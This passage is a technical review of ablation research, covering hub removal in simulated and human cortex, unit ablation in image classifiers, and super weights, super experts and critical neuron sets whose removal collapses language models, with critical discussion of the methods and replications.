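*The Role of Hub Neurons in Modulating Cortical Dynamics* (Gal, Amsalem and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest example of a network that stays connected but stops behaving normally. The team simulated a small piece of rodent cortex in detail, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons communicate. Each neuron sends connections to about 250 others on average, so the circuit has far more routes than it needs to stay connected. Even after the team removed large numbers of hubs, almost all the remaining neurons could still reach one another. Removing 5,000 hubs lengthened the average shortest route between neurons only from 2.48 steps to 2.69.

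The circuit's activity changed much more. In one simulated state, the intact circuit produced synchronized bursts about once a second. Removing 2,977 hubs, just under 10% of the neurons, greatly reduced the number of bursts, and removing 7,993, about a quarter, stopped them. Removing the same numbers of neurons at random did not change the bursting.

Over 97% of the removed hubs were excitatory, compared with 85% of all neurons, so removing them also changed the balance between excitation and inhibition. Gal and colleagues therefore repeated the random removals with the same mix of excitatory and inhibitory neurons as the hubs. This did more damage than ordinary random removal, but less than removing hubs. The number of lost connections didn't explain most of the difference either.

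They also fed the circuit a rhythmic signal like the one the cortex receives when an animal watches moving bars. The intact circuit's response was more synchronized than the signal. This was still true after the circuit lost 2,500 random neurons, but after it lost 2,500 hubs, its response was less synchronized than the signal. When the neurons were already firing without synchrony, removing hubs still had a greater effect than removing random neurons, but the gap was smaller. These results measure activity, not task performance, and a circuit might do useful work without bursting.

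Tests on the human brain are much rarer. For *Immediate neural impact and incomplete compensation after semantic hub disconnection* (2023), Kocsis, Jenison and colleagues recorded brain activity in two epilepsy patients during surgery. To reach the source of the seizures, the surgeons had to disconnect the left anterior temporal lobe, a region that may act as a hub for the meaning of words. The team recorded from language and hearing areas elsewhere in the brain before the disconnection and again starting about 23 minutes after it.

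The patients heard sentences that led them to expect a certain last word, such as "park" in a sentence about New York's Central Park. Sometimes they heard a similar word instead, such as "bark". Before the disconnection, the hearing areas responded differently to expected and unexpected words. Afterward, this difference shrank in both patients, while some high-frequency responses to speech became much stronger. The first response to the timing of the consonant barely changed. Some interactions between the remaining areas weakened and others strengthened, which Kocsis and colleagues interpret as rapid but incomplete compensation.

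Two months later, both patients still scored at least 92% on control questions, but they had trouble combining the sound of a word with the context of the sentence. The loss was fairly specific, unlike the collapse of a star network. It's hard to say how much of it came from losing a hub in particular, because one patient also lost more tissue in a later step of the operation, and the study had no comparison patients who lost a similar amount of tissue outside a hub. The University of Iowa (2023) claims in a news article about the research that the findings disprove theories that question the need for specific hubs. Two patients are too few to support that claim, especially since some of these theories allow for slower compensation.

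### What carries over to trained networks

In a fully connected layer, every neuron is connected to every neuron in the previous and next layers. All neurons therefore have the same number of connections, or degree, so none is a hub in the graph sense. Paul and colleagues note that targeted removal is equivalent to random failure when all nodes have the same degree. Taken literally, this would mean that an attacker with full knowledge of the layer could do no more damage than random failure would.

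But this is only true of connectivity. Suppose two layers of 1,000 neurons are joined by a million weights. If we removed 999 neurons from each layer, the last two would still be connected, but they could hardly compute what all 2,000 did. Setting one weight to zero would leave the other 999,999 connections in place, yet Llama-7B stops producing meaningful text when it loses one particular weight. Connectivity is even less informative in a transformer, because the residual stream carries signals past every attention head and feed-forward layer. Removing one of these parts therefore never disconnects the output from the input, however badly the model then performs.

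Defining a hub by the size of its weights also has problems. Many neurons output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. If we multiply all of such a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the neuron now looks like a hub if we count only incoming weights. Multiplying the total incoming weight by the total outgoing weight avoids this, but still ignores how often the neuron is active and whether other neurons cancel its effect. Large weights are also often not critical, as the ablations of Llama-7B showed.

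The remaining option is to define a hub as a component whose ablation does unusually great damage. This definition captures the damage we care about, but it makes "networks fail when they lose their hubs" true by definition. To learn more, researchers could check whether a measurement on the intact network predicts which components are hubs, or whether hubs found on one task also matter for others. The spiking-network study suggests two controls, removing the same number of random neurons and, separately, removing random connections with the same total weight. The same controls would help with critical neuron sets, which are small groups of neurons whose joint removal makes a language model collapse.

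## What happens when units are removed from image classifiers

Image classifiers are convenient for ablation experiments because researchers can easily measure the damage by counting mistakes on thousands of labeled images. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used such experiments to test whether networks that generalize, meaning that they classify new images correctly, and networks that have only memorized their training images depend on individual components to different degrees.

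The experiments used three networks. One was a small fully connected network trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The other two were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and use a grid called a feature map to record where each filter's pattern appears. An 11-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a 50-layer network was trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A "unit" here means one neuron in the digit network or one whole feature map in the convolutional networks.

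### Cumulative ablation

Large networks often survive the loss of any one unit, so Morcos and colleagues removed more and more of them, a method called cumulative ablation. They credit Cheney and colleagues with using it a year earlier to measure robustness, though not to study generalization. In their own tests, they set units to zero in random order, without retraining, and measured accuracy as the number of missing units grew. The resulting curve starts at the accuracy of the intact network and ends at the level of guessing. The area under it summarizes how well a network holds up:

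$$A = \int_0^1 a(f)\,df$$

Here $a(f)$ is the accuracy after a share $f$ of the units has gone. The slower the decline, the larger the area.

They chose zeros because replacing a feature map with its average did significantly more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks. Li and Janson found that zeros did more damage than averages in GPT-2-small. A likely reason for the difference is that units in the CIFAR-10 networks output zero whenever their total input is negative, so later layers often received zeros during training.

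### Memorization and generalization

To force some networks to memorize, Morcos and colleagues shuffled some or all of the training labels. If a picture of a frog is randomly labeled "truck", a network can learn that label only by memorizing the picture. The networks still learned nearly all their training images, so the researchers compared their accuracy on those images. As the researchers removed units, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than those trained on true labels, although a larger share of shuffled labels didn't always mean a faster decline. Adding random noise to every unit also harmed the memorizing networks more.

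Their explanation is that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity than learning general patterns, so removing units at random is more likely to affect ones in use. If so, the memorizing networks were fragile because more of their units mattered, which is nearly the opposite of concentration. Narrow margins would also explain the result. Storing more associations in the rose-and-steak network left less room for error, and in a crowded network, noise on every unit could change an answer that doesn't depend on any particular unit.

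In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) measured how many units had to be removed to change a network's answer for a single image. They gave wrong labels to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a network until it had learned nearly all of them. For each of 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled images, they then zeroed the most important units one at a time until the network's answer changed. This took 5.1 units on average for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. The units were scattered over many layers, and removing those for a mislabeled image did less harm to the network's other answers than removing those for a correctly labeled one.

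Each memorized image depends on a small group of units, but different images can depend on different groups. If a network memorizes thousands of images, removing almost any of its units could therefore cause some errors, even if the network has no hub that many images depend on.

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the link holds without shuffled labels. They trained 200 networks of the same design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The five networks that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200, networks that made more errors on new images tended to have smaller areas under the ablation curve, although the networks formed separate clusters rather than a smooth line.

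In a further experiment, they trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of images per update). The rank correlation between the area under the curve and accuracy on new images was 0.914, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They then repeatedly drew 48 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. Their pick was the best of the 48 in 13% of draws, among the best five in 83% and among the best ten in 98%. Picking at random would achieve about 2%, 10% and 21%.

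This could be useful because it estimates how well a network generalizes without setting aside labeled images for testing. *AL2* (2020), which introduces a training penalty on a network's activations, uses the area this way and reports that it agrees with other evidence about generalization. But the penalty also increased the area during a stage of training when networks with and without it performed similarly, so the area can change without a matching change in accuracy.

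A correlation of 0.914 doesn't show that reliance on individual units causes poor generalization. Morcos and colleagues varied the learning rate in both experiments, and it could affect generalization and tolerance to damage separately. They also deliberately shuffled labels, which showed that memorizing makes a network more sensitive to damage but left open whether that sensitivity makes it generalize worse. The correlation was measured on small networks and one simple dataset, and Morcos and colleagues asked for tests on more complicated data. Maini and colleagues strengthened the evidence linking memorization to reliance on individual units but did not repeat the comparison across training settings.

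### Dropout and batch normalization

Morcos and colleagues suspected that dropout, which switches off random units during training, would only partly reduce a network's reliance on individual units. A memorizing network could copy each piece of information into just enough units to survive the share that dropout removes, and further copies would not help.

Digit networks trained with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%, some on true labels and others on shuffled labels, all lost little training accuracy until the share of missing units reached the fraction dropped in training. Beyond that point, the networks with shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster. The networks with true labels were about equally robust whichever fraction they had trained with, so the amount of dropout alone did not determine how many units a network could lose.

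If a network stores an item in $c$ separate units and loses a random share $f$ of all its units, the chance of losing every copy is about $f^c$. With three copies, that chance is 2.7% when 30% of the units are removed and 21.6% when 60% are.

Batch normalization had a broader effect. It rescales each unit's activity during training, using the average and spread of that activity over a batch of images. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust to cumulative ablation than networks trained without it. The method does not deliberately remove units, so the added robustness was a side effect.

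### Units that respond to one class

If we could recognize important units without removing them, ablation would be much less laborious. One candidate measure is class selectivity, which compares a unit's average activity for its favorite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average activity for all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

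A unit's class selectivity score is 0 if the unit is equally active for every class, and 1 if it responds to only one class. A unit whose activity averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. The score is an imperfect measure of information, because a unit that carries a little information about every class scores low.

Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, explain that researchers had paid a lot of attention to units that respond mainly to one class, such as "cat neurons", because they are easy to interpret. But selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from removing a unit was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later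 layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) offered another explanation for part of this result in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. They removed neurons from fully connected networks in order of selectivity instead of at random. Across a whole network, selectivity was again a poor predictor of a neuron's importance, but within a single layer, removing the most selective neurons generally did more damage. The first layer extracts general features that the deeper layers need, so its neurons are important but not very selective. Deeper neurons are more selective but often redundant. Pooling the layers therefore hides the link between selectivity and importance within each layer, an example of Simpson's paradox.

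This doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Morcos and colleagues also examined the layers of their convolutional networks separately and found no positive relationship. Batch normalization may account for some of the difference, since those networks used it and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network whose layers form four successive modules, on ImageNet. In the first three modules, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random. In the last module, which feeds the final decision, it did more damage. Selective units in the earlier modules mattered more during the first few passes through the data than later, so some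 of them may be leftovers from early training. Training networks to suppress selectivity from the start reduced accuracy, but suppressing it only after the first few passes made little difference.

### Losses that an average hides

All these comparisons rely on overall accuracy, which can hide serious losses. Suppose a classifier is tested on 50,000 images, 50 from each of 1,000 classes, and gets 37,500 right, or 75%, including 40 of the 50 school buses. If removing one unit makes it miss every school bus and changes nothing else, it gets 37,460 right, and its accuracy falls only to 74.92%. If it also stops mistaking 40 other vehicles for school buses and labels them correctly instead, its overall accuracy doesn't change.

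Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed that real networks lose classes in this way. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, a reply to Morcos and colleagues, they trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognize 365 kinds of places, then removed its units one at a time. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class had 200 test images, so those two classes lost 76 correct answers, about half of the net loss across all 365.

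Other units were even more important to a single class. Removing one that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed. Zhou and colleagues also removed units in the order that most harmed a chosen class. On average, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference.

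Measuring damage by the worst-hit class exaggerates it somewhat, because with hundreds of classes and only 50 to 200 test images in each, some class is likely to do badly by chance. To help control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units, and the worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed single units. The classes damaged by removing a unit also matched the images that activated it, which chance would not explain.

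Selectivity looks much more useful when we measure damage to individual classes. In AlexNet, removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues used measurements from intact networks to predict which of the 365 classes would be hurt most by removing a given unit. They were right about 38% of the time in networks they had not used to build the prediction. Selectivity is therefore a better guide to what a unit does than to how much its removal affects the whole network.

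Batch normalization and dropout both made AlexNet's classes less dependent on single units. However, applying dropout to the fifth convolutional layer made units in the fourth more important to particular classes. Someone who tested only the fifth layer would have overestimated the benefit.

More recent work finds the same pattern in an audio model. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that switching off neurons specific to a class affected that class more than switching off random neurons did. Switching off neurons specific to angry and happy speech made the model worse at recognizing those emotions but changed its accuracy on the others only slightly.

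### Choosing the most damaging units

Random-order ablation measures average damage, so it can miss a vulnerable spot. If the two imaginary networks with 100 components choose among ten classes and guess at random once their margin is too small, they have about the same area under the accuracy curve. The even network stays correct through 50 removals and then drops to 10% accuracy, so its area is about $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$. The concentrated network fails only when it loses its large component. When a random fraction $f$ of the components has been removed, the large one is among them with probability $f$, so the average accuracy is $1 - 0.9f$ and the area is again 0.55.

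The two networks would therefore look equally robust in a random-order test, and would differ only in how much the results varied between runs. In the shuffled-label experiments on the convolutional networks, Morcos and colleagues also removed units only from the last three layers, even though they found that removing units from early layers does more damage.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, went looking for the most damaging units directly. They studied Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters, and scored each filter $i$ by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

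$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\right]$$

One method scores filters by adding them to the network one at a time in a random order $\pi$ and recording how much the accuracy $V$ changes when filter $i$ joins the set $S_\pi^i$ of filters already there. The filter's score is the average change over all orders. Unlike removing one filter at a time, this method gives credit to filters that can substitute for each other. If either of two identical filters is enough, each gets half the credit for their joint contribution.

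When Ghorbani and Zou removed the ten filters with the highest scores, accuracy fell from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters left it unchanged. A random set of 20 has only about a 2% chance of including even one of the top 20, so a few random trials would probably have missed the weakness. The targeted removals are much better evidence for concentration than the random-order curves, since removing about 0.1% of the filters was enough to ruin the network. Ghorbani and Zou replaced each removed filter's output with its average, so artificial zeros did not cause the collapse, though the replacement values could still have done harm in other ways.

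They also tested dropout against targeted removal, using a smaller network that classifies faces by gender. A version trained with 50% dropout of its filters was slightly less accurate than the ordinary version (95% instead of 98%) but more robust. Removing its top 30 filters, about 1% of the total, still destroyed its performance. This supports the conclusion of Morcos and colleagues that dropout offers limited protection. It also shows that removing carefully chosen filters can destroy performance even when they make up a far smaller fraction of the network than was dropped in training.

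In newer architectures, the important units aren't in one predictable place. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two image transformers with nearly identical structures but different initial training. The pattern of which layers had the most influential neurons was nearly reversed between the two. Wang and colleagues conclude that the essential neurons are sparse and many of the others redundant, but the comparison between layers used estimates of influence, not ablation.

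The size of individual weights isn't a reliable guide to their importance either. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked the weights of several classifiers by size and by the accuracy lost when each was zeroed. At most about a quarter of the largest 10% of weights were also among the most important 10%. That is more than the tenth expected by chance, but most of the important weights are not among the largest. Part of the mismatch may be noise, since zeroing one weight in a large network usually changes few answers.

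Chen and colleagues also removed weights and retrained the rest. Removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights by size caused damage that retraining could not repair, but the network recovered almost fully when they removed other groups from the largest 10%. This result is closer to the claim about concentration than any of the 2018 results, because it identifies weights that the network could not replace even with more training. But it concerns individual connections, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the findings about whole units.

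Vision components within one model can also differ greatly in the share of neurons they can lose before failing. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* reports that InstructBLIP stopped perceiving images properly only after 8% to 26% of the neurons in its vision encoder were masked. In the small module that passes visual information to the language model, masking 0.33% to 1.63% was enough. Neither kind of damage destroyed the model's ability to write fluently, but losing critical neurons in its language model did.

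## Weights, neurons and experts whose removal disables a language model

Removing about 0.1% of Inception-v3's filters was enough to ruin it. Some language models fail after losing a far smaller share of their components, and a few fail after losing a single weight. Researchers call these weak points super weights, massive weights, super experts and critical neurons. Despite the different names, most of the evidence concerns one small region, the feed-forward layers in the first few blocks.

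In most of these models, a feed-forward layer has three matrices of weights. The gate and up projections each turn the incoming list of numbers $x$ into a much longer list. The layer passes the first long list through a non-linear function $\sigma$ and multiplies the two lists together entry by entry (written $\odot$). The down projection then shrinks the result to fit the residual stream:

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

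Each entry of $h$ is the activity of one hidden neuron. That neuron's incoming weights are one row of the gate matrix and one row of the up matrix, and its outgoing weights are one column of the down matrix.

### One weight in seven billion

Entry $j$ of the layer's output is a sum over all the hidden neurons:

$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,h_k$$

This sum has thousands of terms, and normally none dominates. Yu, Wang and colleagues look for layers where one does in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), the research behind Apple's summary. They run a single prompt through the model and plot the largest entry of $h$ and the largest entry of $y$ in every layer. A spike in $h$ alone may not matter, because the neuron's outgoing weights may pass on little of it, and a spike in $y$ alone could be the sum of many modest terms. If both spike in the same layer, one product $W_{jk}h_k$ probably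 accounts for nearly all of $y_j$, and the positions of the two spikes give the coordinates of the weight.

In Llama-7B, both spikes occur in layer 2 (the third block, since numbering starts at zero), at hidden neuron 7003 and output coordinate 3968. After finding a super weight, Yu and colleagues set it to zero and search again, repeating this until the largest activations have mostly disappeared.

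The spikes only identify a candidate, so they then tested what happens without it:

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed, its large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Yu and colleagues describe the damaged model's accuracy as guessing, which slightly overstates the damage. Guessing would average about 29% on these tests, and the damaged model still got 39.6% on a set of easy science questions with four options. It did much worse on LAMBADA, where it had to supply the last word of a passage itself and its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

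In one example, given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top choice is "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, removing the weight about doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold.

The last row of the table tests how the weight affects the model. The weight produces a massive activation, an internal value far larger than nearly all the others. Restoring that value by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in some other way. It multiplies the activity of neuron 7003 at every token, not only where the massive activation appears.

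Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights. Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to move super weights, since the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B have them at the same coordinates as the original models.

### The neurons that feed the large value

A super weight can produce a huge output only if its neuron is very active, so the neuron's incoming weights should matter too. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) tested this in the Llama-3 family. The researchers fed each model the special marker that starts a text, found the early layer where the massive activations begin, and picked the five most active hidden neurons there. They call the incoming weights of those neurons "massive weights". Llama-3-8B has $2 \times 5 \times 4096 = 40{,}960$ of them, or 0.0005% of the model's weights.

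Zeroing them lowered average accuracy on five tests from 73.0% to 39.4%. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 38.9% in the 70-billion-parameter model and from 81.3% to 38.1% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Guessing would score about 40%, so the much larger models were no more resistant to the damage.

Oh and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the incoming weights of those five neurons and zeroing all the others in the same two matrices. This removed thousands of times as many weights, but Llama-3-8B still scored 71.0% and the largest model 76.4%. The 70-billion-parameter model fell to 59.4%. They conclude that pre-training concentrates on massive weights. But the experiment left every other layer intact, so it shows only that most of one early layer is dispensable and can't establish where learning is concentrated in the model as a whole.

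A super weight is an outgoing weight of a very active neuron, and massive weights are the incoming weights of such neurons. Removing either kind eliminates the same large value, so they aren't independent weak points.

### Super experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses the experts for each token, and every expert has its own down projection. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* defines a super expert as one whose largest down-projection output is in the top 0.5% among all experts and more than a tenth of the highest in the model. The expert must also be in a layer where massive activations form. This last condition excludes some experts in the final layers that also produce extreme values but are less important.

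Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and three of them qualify. Layers 1, 2 and 3 contain one each, numbered 68, 92 and 82 respectively. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, while the next expert reached only 63.5. The team removed the super experts from this model and three others:

| Model | Super experts | Average test score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2% → 55.0% | 8.70 → 59.86 |
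| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3% → 43.9% | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8% → 49.4% | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6% → 1.8% | 3.33 → 5.18 |

Removing randomly chosen experts instead changed almost nothing. In Qwen3, the average over five random trials was 70.4%.

The first three models got worse on these tests without becoming useless. Qwen3's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 42.4% on grade-school math problems, but by only about three points on easy science questions. DeepSeek-R1 took harder tests, which require long written solutions, and failed nearly all of them. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 79.3% to zero.

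DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose by only about half, which on its own would suggest moderate damage. OLMo-7B had the opposite result, with ruined perplexity but fairly good multiple-choice scores. DeepSeek-R1 may have failed because small errors accumulate in long answers. If the damage gave each token a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending the answer off course, a 100-token answer would stay on course about 90% of the time, but a 5,000-token answer would do so less than 1% of the time.

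A finding by Oh and colleagues in Mixtral may help explain why three experts can matter so much even though each token passes through only a few. In the layer with the massive weights, the router sends the opening marker, which starts every text, almost entirely to one expert. Oh and colleagues call it expert 4 in layer 2, while the super-experts team lists expert 3 in layer 1. These are probably the same expert, since the first numbering seems to start from one and the second from zero.

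### Critical neuron sets

Qin and colleagues searched for neurons without assuming that a massive activation is involved. Their method has two stages. First they take a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, add random noise to the numbers that represent it, and record how much each neuron's activity changes. The importance of neuron $s$ is its average change over $K = 100$ noisy copies:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|A_s - A_{i,s}\right|$$

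Here $A_s$ is the neuron's activity on the clean passage and $A_{i,s}$ is its activity on noisy copy $i$. In the second stage they zero the top-ranked neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity has risen at least tenfold. The neurons zeroed by then are the critical set.

They found a set in all 21 models they tried, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The sets contained between 3 and 45 neurons. These six models show the range:

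| Model | Neurons in the set | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.18 | 1.76 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | $6.25 \times 10^{21}$ |

Disrupting critical neurons raised Gemma-7B's perplexity by 20 orders of magnitude and Qwen2.5-72B's about 2,200-fold, or a little over three orders of magnitude. The paper's abstract combines these two results in its claim that the disruption can make a 72-billion-parameter model collapse, "with perplexity increasing by up to 20 orders of magnitude".

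A model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, so a perplexity far above that means the model is confidently wrong. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B ended up with very different perplexities, but both were useless, scoring exactly zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues ran.

Those zeros should also be interpreted with caution. GPQA-Diamond, one of the benchmarks, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and a score of zero means that the model gave no usable answers. The scoring was strict even for intact models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored only 18.7% on this benchmark before any damage, which is below the level expected from guessing.

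At the other end of the range, Qwen2.5-32B barely met the threshold for collapse. Masking 45 neurons raised its perplexity to 101 on one body of text and from 11 to 94 on another, slightly less than tenfold. The set might be larger than necessary. The search adds neurons strictly in order of rank, so if the 45th neuron matters, the set includes all 44 ranked above it, whether or not they contribute.

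Qin and colleagues also count an unusually large number of neurons, over 1.1 billion in the 72-billion-parameter model, or about one for every 65 weights. A hidden neuron in a model of that size has thousands of weights, so their count must include much more than hidden neurons. Most of the critical neurons are in the down projection and appear to be entries of its output $y$. The claim that removing three of 1.1 billion neurons can disable a model therefore can't be compared directly with results for hidden neurons.

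The ranking did find critical neurons that other methods missed. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 neurons chosen at random, by the size of their activity, or by how strongly small changes in them affect perplexity, and perplexity rose no more than modestly. The critical neurons were the same for any passage longer than ten tokens, in all five languages tested, and they remained the same after further training.

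### Four neurons that cover for one another

The Paris example, in which a model lost its answer only at the third masked neuron, left open whether the third neuron was the important one or the three backed one another up. For two smaller models, Qin and colleagues settled this by masking every possible combination of the four critical neurons:

| Neurons masked | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B |
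|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Masking each of the four neurons separately raises the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B by 3.1%, 2.2%, 2.8% and 1.1%. If these effects were independent, masking all four would multiply them and give a perplexity of about 19.6. The actual perplexity is about 80,000 times higher. Any one of the four is enough to keep the model running almost normally, so the neurons are redundant, and performance collapses only when all four are masked.

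Qin and colleagues suggest that when some neurons in the set are removed, the rest partly compensate. This fits their table much better than their description of the set as a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends critically on the others. Such a circuit would fail when it lost its first neuron, but the table shows no such failure.

If each neuron had an independent 1% chance of failing, a model with one indispensable neuron would fail 1% of the time, but a model that needs only one of four neurons to work would fail once in 100 million times. Llama-3.2-1B, which concentrates an essential function in four such neurons, is therefore well protected against accidents, but not against an attacker who knows all four. Testing the model by removing one neuron at a time would have made all four seem nearly irrelevant.

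### Searches that find nothing

A search can prove that removing three neurons is enough to disable a model, but a search that finds nothing, or only a large set, doesn't rule out a small set that it missed. This makes it harder to tell how general these weak points are.

In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues of Amazon Web Services published a replication covering ten models. In five of them, they zeroed the super weights at the coordinates reported by Yu and colleagues, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. It went from 13.09 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 9.48 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and became too large to compute in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, fell to between 25% and 34% in these four models.

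The fifth was OLMo-7B, whose perplexity also became far worse, although its ARC-Easy accuracy fell only to 60.5%. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. But they zeroed only two weights in this model, while Yu and colleagues list four, so incomplete damage might be part of the reason.

The replication had no coordinates for the other five models, so it zeroed the two largest weights instead. Perplexity and accuracy stayed practically the same in all five (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B). The replication's abstract presents this as evidence that the collapse "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

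The search method is a more likely explanation for at least three of the five, because Qin and colleagues found critical sets in Qwen2.5-1.5B and in the instruction-tuned versions of both Llama-3.2 models. A weight's size alone is a poor guide to its importance, as it was in image classifiers. Even Llama-7B's super weight isn't its largest weight. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that a search based on activation spikes may find critical weights that theirs missed.

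The replication zeroed only two weights, which may also have been too few to disable these models even if both were in the right places. In both Llama-3.2 models, masking any three of the four critical neurons did limited harm, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's critical set has 11 neurons.

Gemma-2 is a better candidate for a real exception. Oh and colleagues, who chose which weights to remove by activity instead of weight size, found that the Gemma-2 family lost almost nothing when they zeroed its massive weights. Erasing the whole gate and up projections in the same layer did no more damage. Gemma-2 has extra steps that rescale the output of each attention and feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream, which would limit the effect of any one huge value. They removed weights from only one layer, though, so a critical set might exist elsewhere. The Gemma-7B model that failed so badly in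 Qin and colleagues' tests belongs to the earlier generation, which has a different design.

Other models fell in between. When Oh and colleagues zeroed the incoming weights of 50 neurons in Mixtral's critical expert, the model got considerably worse but did not break down entirely. The attack harmed Phi-3-medium much less than Phi-3-mini.

The search method can also explain large differences in the size of a critical set. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* ranked the neurons of LLaVA and InstructBLIP using pictures of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and cups. For every kind, masking five neurons in the gate projections of LLaVA's language model was enough to cause collapse, after which the model produced only end-of-text markers. For InstructBLIP, the number of neurons that had to be masked ranged from 1,200 with pictures of cars to 10,600 with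 pictures of trains.

The huge apparent difference in robustness may partly reflect how the team searched the two models. They ranked LLaVA's neurons by activity alone and InstructBLIP's by activity multiplied by the estimated effect on the model's error. They also masked InstructBLIP's neurons in steps of 100, so they could not have detected a set of five.

Another reason to doubt the figure for InstructBLIP is that its language model, Vicuna-7B, is a fine-tuned Llama. Yu and colleagues found one super weight in each of the 7-billion-parameter models from Llama's first two generations, and fine-tuning did not move the super weight in the models they checked. InstructBLIP therefore probably contains a single weight whose removal would disable it. Zeroing that weight would be an easy test.

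### A company test on mixture-of-experts models

Andrew Wesel of the AI company Ceramic looked for individual super weights inside experts, a test he describes in the company's September 2025 blog post, *Language Models Are Getting Harder to Kill*. He adapted Apple's code to record every expert separately, flagged any down projection whose input and output both exceeded 50, and zeroed the weights connecting the large input to the large output.

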